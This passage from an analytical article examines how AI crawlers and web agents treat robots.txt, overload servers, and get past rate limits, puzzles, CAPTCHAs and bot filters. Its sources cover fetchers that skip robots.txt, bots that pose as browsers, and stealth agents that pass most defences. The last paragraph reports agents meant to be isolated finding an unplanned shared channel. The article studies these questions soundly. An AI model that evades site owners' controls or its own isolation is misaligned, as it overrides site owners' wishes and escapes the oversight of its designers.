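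European law gives some of these requests legal weight. The EU allows anyone to mine text and data that they can lawfully access, unless the rights holder has reserved that use, for example by machine-readable means. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect such reservations. But courts have not settled what counts as a valid reservation. According to Lawenda, a court in Amsterdam found that a robots.txt file was insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers, while one in Budapest accepted robots.txt as a valid objection in a case about a search engine.

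Site owners often don't write their sites' access rules themselves. In Lawenda's study, the share of sites that refused AI training ranged from 0.70% for German sites to 3.82% for Czech sites. Default settings chosen by web platforms and hosting companies produced 15% to 78% of these refusals, depending on the country. When a company refused by default, 60% to 95% of its customers' sites carried the refusal, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to switch it on. A crawler's operator could argue that a default doesn't express the owner's wishes, and the law hasn't settled this question.

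### Who obeys

Kim and colleagues tested three versions of robots.txt in a 2025 study, *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*. Bots complied less as the directives became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file at all, as Chen and colleagues report. Bots used for search-engine optimisation complied most, and search engines' own crawlers were among the least compliant. AI assistants and AI data collectors fell in between. Some apparent violations came from impostors using the name of a well-behaved crawler. One would expect strategic agents to comply less with stricter directives, since a crawler loses more from a ban on whole sections of a site than from a minor restriction.

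Compliance also varies with who runs the crawler. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) found that seven crawlers from large organisations, including OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, obeyed robots.txt, while Bytespider fetched the file and ignored it. The study also triggered visits by 23 crawlers belonging to third-party AI assistants, and 20 of them never fetched the file. These 20 broke the rule without having read it, though their developers could easily have had them check.

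ChatGPT's assistant read and obeyed robots.txt in that study, but by autumn 2026 it had apparently stopped reading the file. Chen and colleagues asked AI services questions about pages on two sites they controlled, then checked the server logs. Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. They saw no requests for the file from OpenAI's fetcher, and none they could attribute to xAI's, which identifies itself as an ordinary browser. Both sites allowed all crawlers, so no fetcher broke a rule in these tests, but a fetcher that never reads robots.txt can obey it only by chance or with information from elsewhere.

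These results match the operators' stated policies. OpenAI's documentation says that because a person initiates these visits, "robots.txt rules may not apply". Perplexity, an AI search company, takes the same position, while Anthropic says that all three of its bots respect the file, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. xAI's documentation does not address the question.

OpenAI's argument has some merit, because a person's browser doesn't read robots.txt either. However, an AI service is closer to a crawler in what it does with the page. A browser shows the page to the person who requested it, while an AI service gives it to software that may rewrite it and use the copy to answer other people's questions.

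Firms that sell bot management also publish compliance figures, and they profit when site owners worry about violations. PPC Land reports that TollBit, one such firm, found that 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed addresses. Cloudflare's *New Robots.txt tab for tracking crawler compliance* (2025) describes a tool that shows customers which crawlers requested forbidden pages and how often. Cloudflare also reported in August 2025 that Perplexity had fetched pages from sites that disallowed its declared crawler. Perplexity disputed this.

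PPC Land cautions that a new agent may have few recorded violations simply because it is obscure. Most robots.txt rules against AI crawlers name particular crawlers, so few rules apply to an agent that few site owners have heard of.

### How a site becomes overloaded

Crawlers can bring down a site even when none of them is designed to. Willis and colleagues cite a case in which AI crawlers competing for training data knocked some small code-hosting sites offline. Their combined traffic resembled a deliberate attack.

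Suppose a small server can answer ten requests per second. It can usually handle the 50 obedient crawlers from the earlier example, which together send five requests per second. One additional crawler that sends 20 requests per second overloads the server, even if the other 50 obey the delay. The rule is therefore not robust to a single violator, by the measure used for robots on a grid.

AI crawlers strain large sites too. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reports that AI bots account for about 35% of page views but more than 65% of the requests that use the most resources. Nearby servers keep copies of the popular pages that people usually read, but AI crawlers tend to request rarely read pages, which have to come from the main data centres.

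A server under strain can return an error with a Retry-After header, which states how long to wait. Unlike a fixed crawl-delay, this wait can be adjusted to current traffic. When Chen and colleagues returned errors that specified a ten-second wait, no service waited that long and then retried. OpenAI's fetcher retried too early after one type of error and gave up after another. Anthropic's gave up after both, which avoided adding load to the server. xAI's sent its usual overlapping requests.

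xAI's fetcher typically made six requests per question and downloaded the whole page each time, although the service read only the first half megabyte. For a page of two megabytes, the server might therefore send 12 megabytes to support one answer.

Crawlers also offer site owners less than they used to. A search engine that copied a page could send readers to it, which gave the owner a reason to let the crawler in. In a Pew Research Center study cited in *terms.txt* (2026), people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of Google visits that showed an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits that did not. They clicked a source cited in the summary on only 1% of visits that showed one. Pew does not claim that the summaries caused the difference, but an owner who gets fewer visitors has less reason to pay to serve crawlers.

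### From asking to enforcing

Site owners who no longer trust robots.txt can have the server refuse requests. The simplest method is to filter by the name that each visitor's software gives. Visitors can give a false name, so this method has the same weakness as the previous section's guard that relied on a record the planner could edit.

A rate limit instead refuses requests from any internet address that sends too many. A limit of 60 per minute is generous for one reader, but 100 students behind a single university address would have to share it. A crawler's operator can stay under the limit by spreading requests over many addresses. At 30 requests per minute each, 1,000 addresses could send 500 requests per second without any reaching the limit. In Chen and colleagues' tests, xAI's requests came from more than a thousand networks, most of which did not appear to be data centres, so blocking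 data centres would have missed most of those networks.

Refusing requests can also hurt the site. After a page returned an overload error and then recovered, Anthropic's service kept reporting the page as broken and did not request it again for the rest of the test, up to about 11 hours. A site that turns an assistant away during a brief surge in traffic may be missing from the assistant's answers for much of the day.

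Chen and colleagues suggest letting agents mark each request as essential or exploratory, so that an overloaded server could serve the essential ones first. Because the server would rely on the agents' own reports, selfish agents would have a reason to mark everything as essential, just as users of a shared machine can have a reason to pad the length of their jobs.

Computational puzzles make each visitor's browser do a short calculation before the server delivers a page. People only have to wait, but a browser that doesn't run scripts can't load the page. The calculations add up mainly for visitors who fetch many pages, though even their total may be small. If a puzzle takes one second and a crawler has to solve one for every page, a million pages take less than 12 days on one processor. A large company could easily supply that much computing.

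In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) tested several defences on sites they built. They sent plain scrapers, automated browsers, and AI web agents, which use a language model to operate a browser. The table shows how many got through. The 16 web-agent set-ups are versions of six products.

| Defence | Plain scrapers, of 3 | Automated browsers, of 3 | AI web-agent set-ups, of 16 |
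|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| Filter on declared names | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| Computational puzzle | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| Cloudflare's silent browser check | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Only one scraper obeyed robots.txt. It does so by default, but its user can turn that setting off. The puzzle stopped all the plain scrapers but none of the web agents, which run real browsers. Two of the six products had a version that passed every defence. People also passed every defence, but Fayolle and colleagues warn that stacking several CAPTCHAs could make a site hard to use.

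They also found that technical details of a visitor's connection and browser distinguished every web agent from human visitors. Stealth modes, which some agents offer to avoid detection, often made the agents easier to spot. A site could use these details to block agents, but it would have to collect them from human visitors as well, and advertisers use similar methods to track people.

### Identity and payment

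Under a draft IETF standard, a bot attaches a cryptographic signature to its requests so that a server can verify who operates it. Impostors could no longer pose as a good crawler, and site owners could set a separate limit for each operator. Human visitors would not need to do anything. But in blocking bad bots, sites might also block a small archive or research project that hadn't adopted signatures.

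An operator can also decline to sign and have its bot pose as a browser. US law has not settled whether an agent must identify itself. In August 2026, a federal appeals court vacated a preliminary injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent working inside customers' accounts, according to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026). The dispute centred on the developer's decision not to declare the agent as AI.

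Payment per crawl goes further, because the server withholds a page until the crawler's operator pays. This could compensate site owners for the traffic and discourage needless requests. Human readers pay nothing, but crawlers that serve the public without earning money may have to stay away. The site may also disappear from AI answers if operators refuse to pay.

Operators can pay less by reusing pages they have already fetched. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all answered one customer's question from a page fetched for another customer. If a fetch costs one cent and the copy supports 500 answers, the page's owner earns one cent for all 500. The server logs only the fetch, so the owner cannot tell how often the service used the page.

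Stronger defences are becoming defaults, as robots.txt rules did. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* found that only 5.7% of sites using Cloudflare had switched on its option to block AI bots, according to UC San Diego. *Get In, Decide, Prove* reports that one large network now blocks bots it classifies as agents from pages with advertisements on new sites, unless the owner changes the setting. This default will reach many more sites than an opt-in setting would, but it may also turn away an agent that a customer has sent to buy something.

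### Coordination that nobody designed

Reusing copies saves small sites a good deal of traffic, since one fetch can serve many people. But if one person's question prompts a fetch just before the site's owner corrects an error, other users may receive the uncorrected version for about half an hour from OpenAI, or for a day or more from Anthropic and xAI.

Owners can also post a rule asking services not to keep copies, but the three services largely ignored it. In mid-October 2026, Anthropic's service began fetching a fresh copy for each question when a page on Chen and colleagues' test sites carried the strictest version of the request, but it did not do so consistently on a public site. The request had not changed, so the improvement presumably came from a decision at Anthropic.

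Agents can also coordinate through a shared environment against their designers' wishes. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found an unplanned shared channel. Törnberg treats that incident as evidence that institutions emerge through interaction as well as by design.
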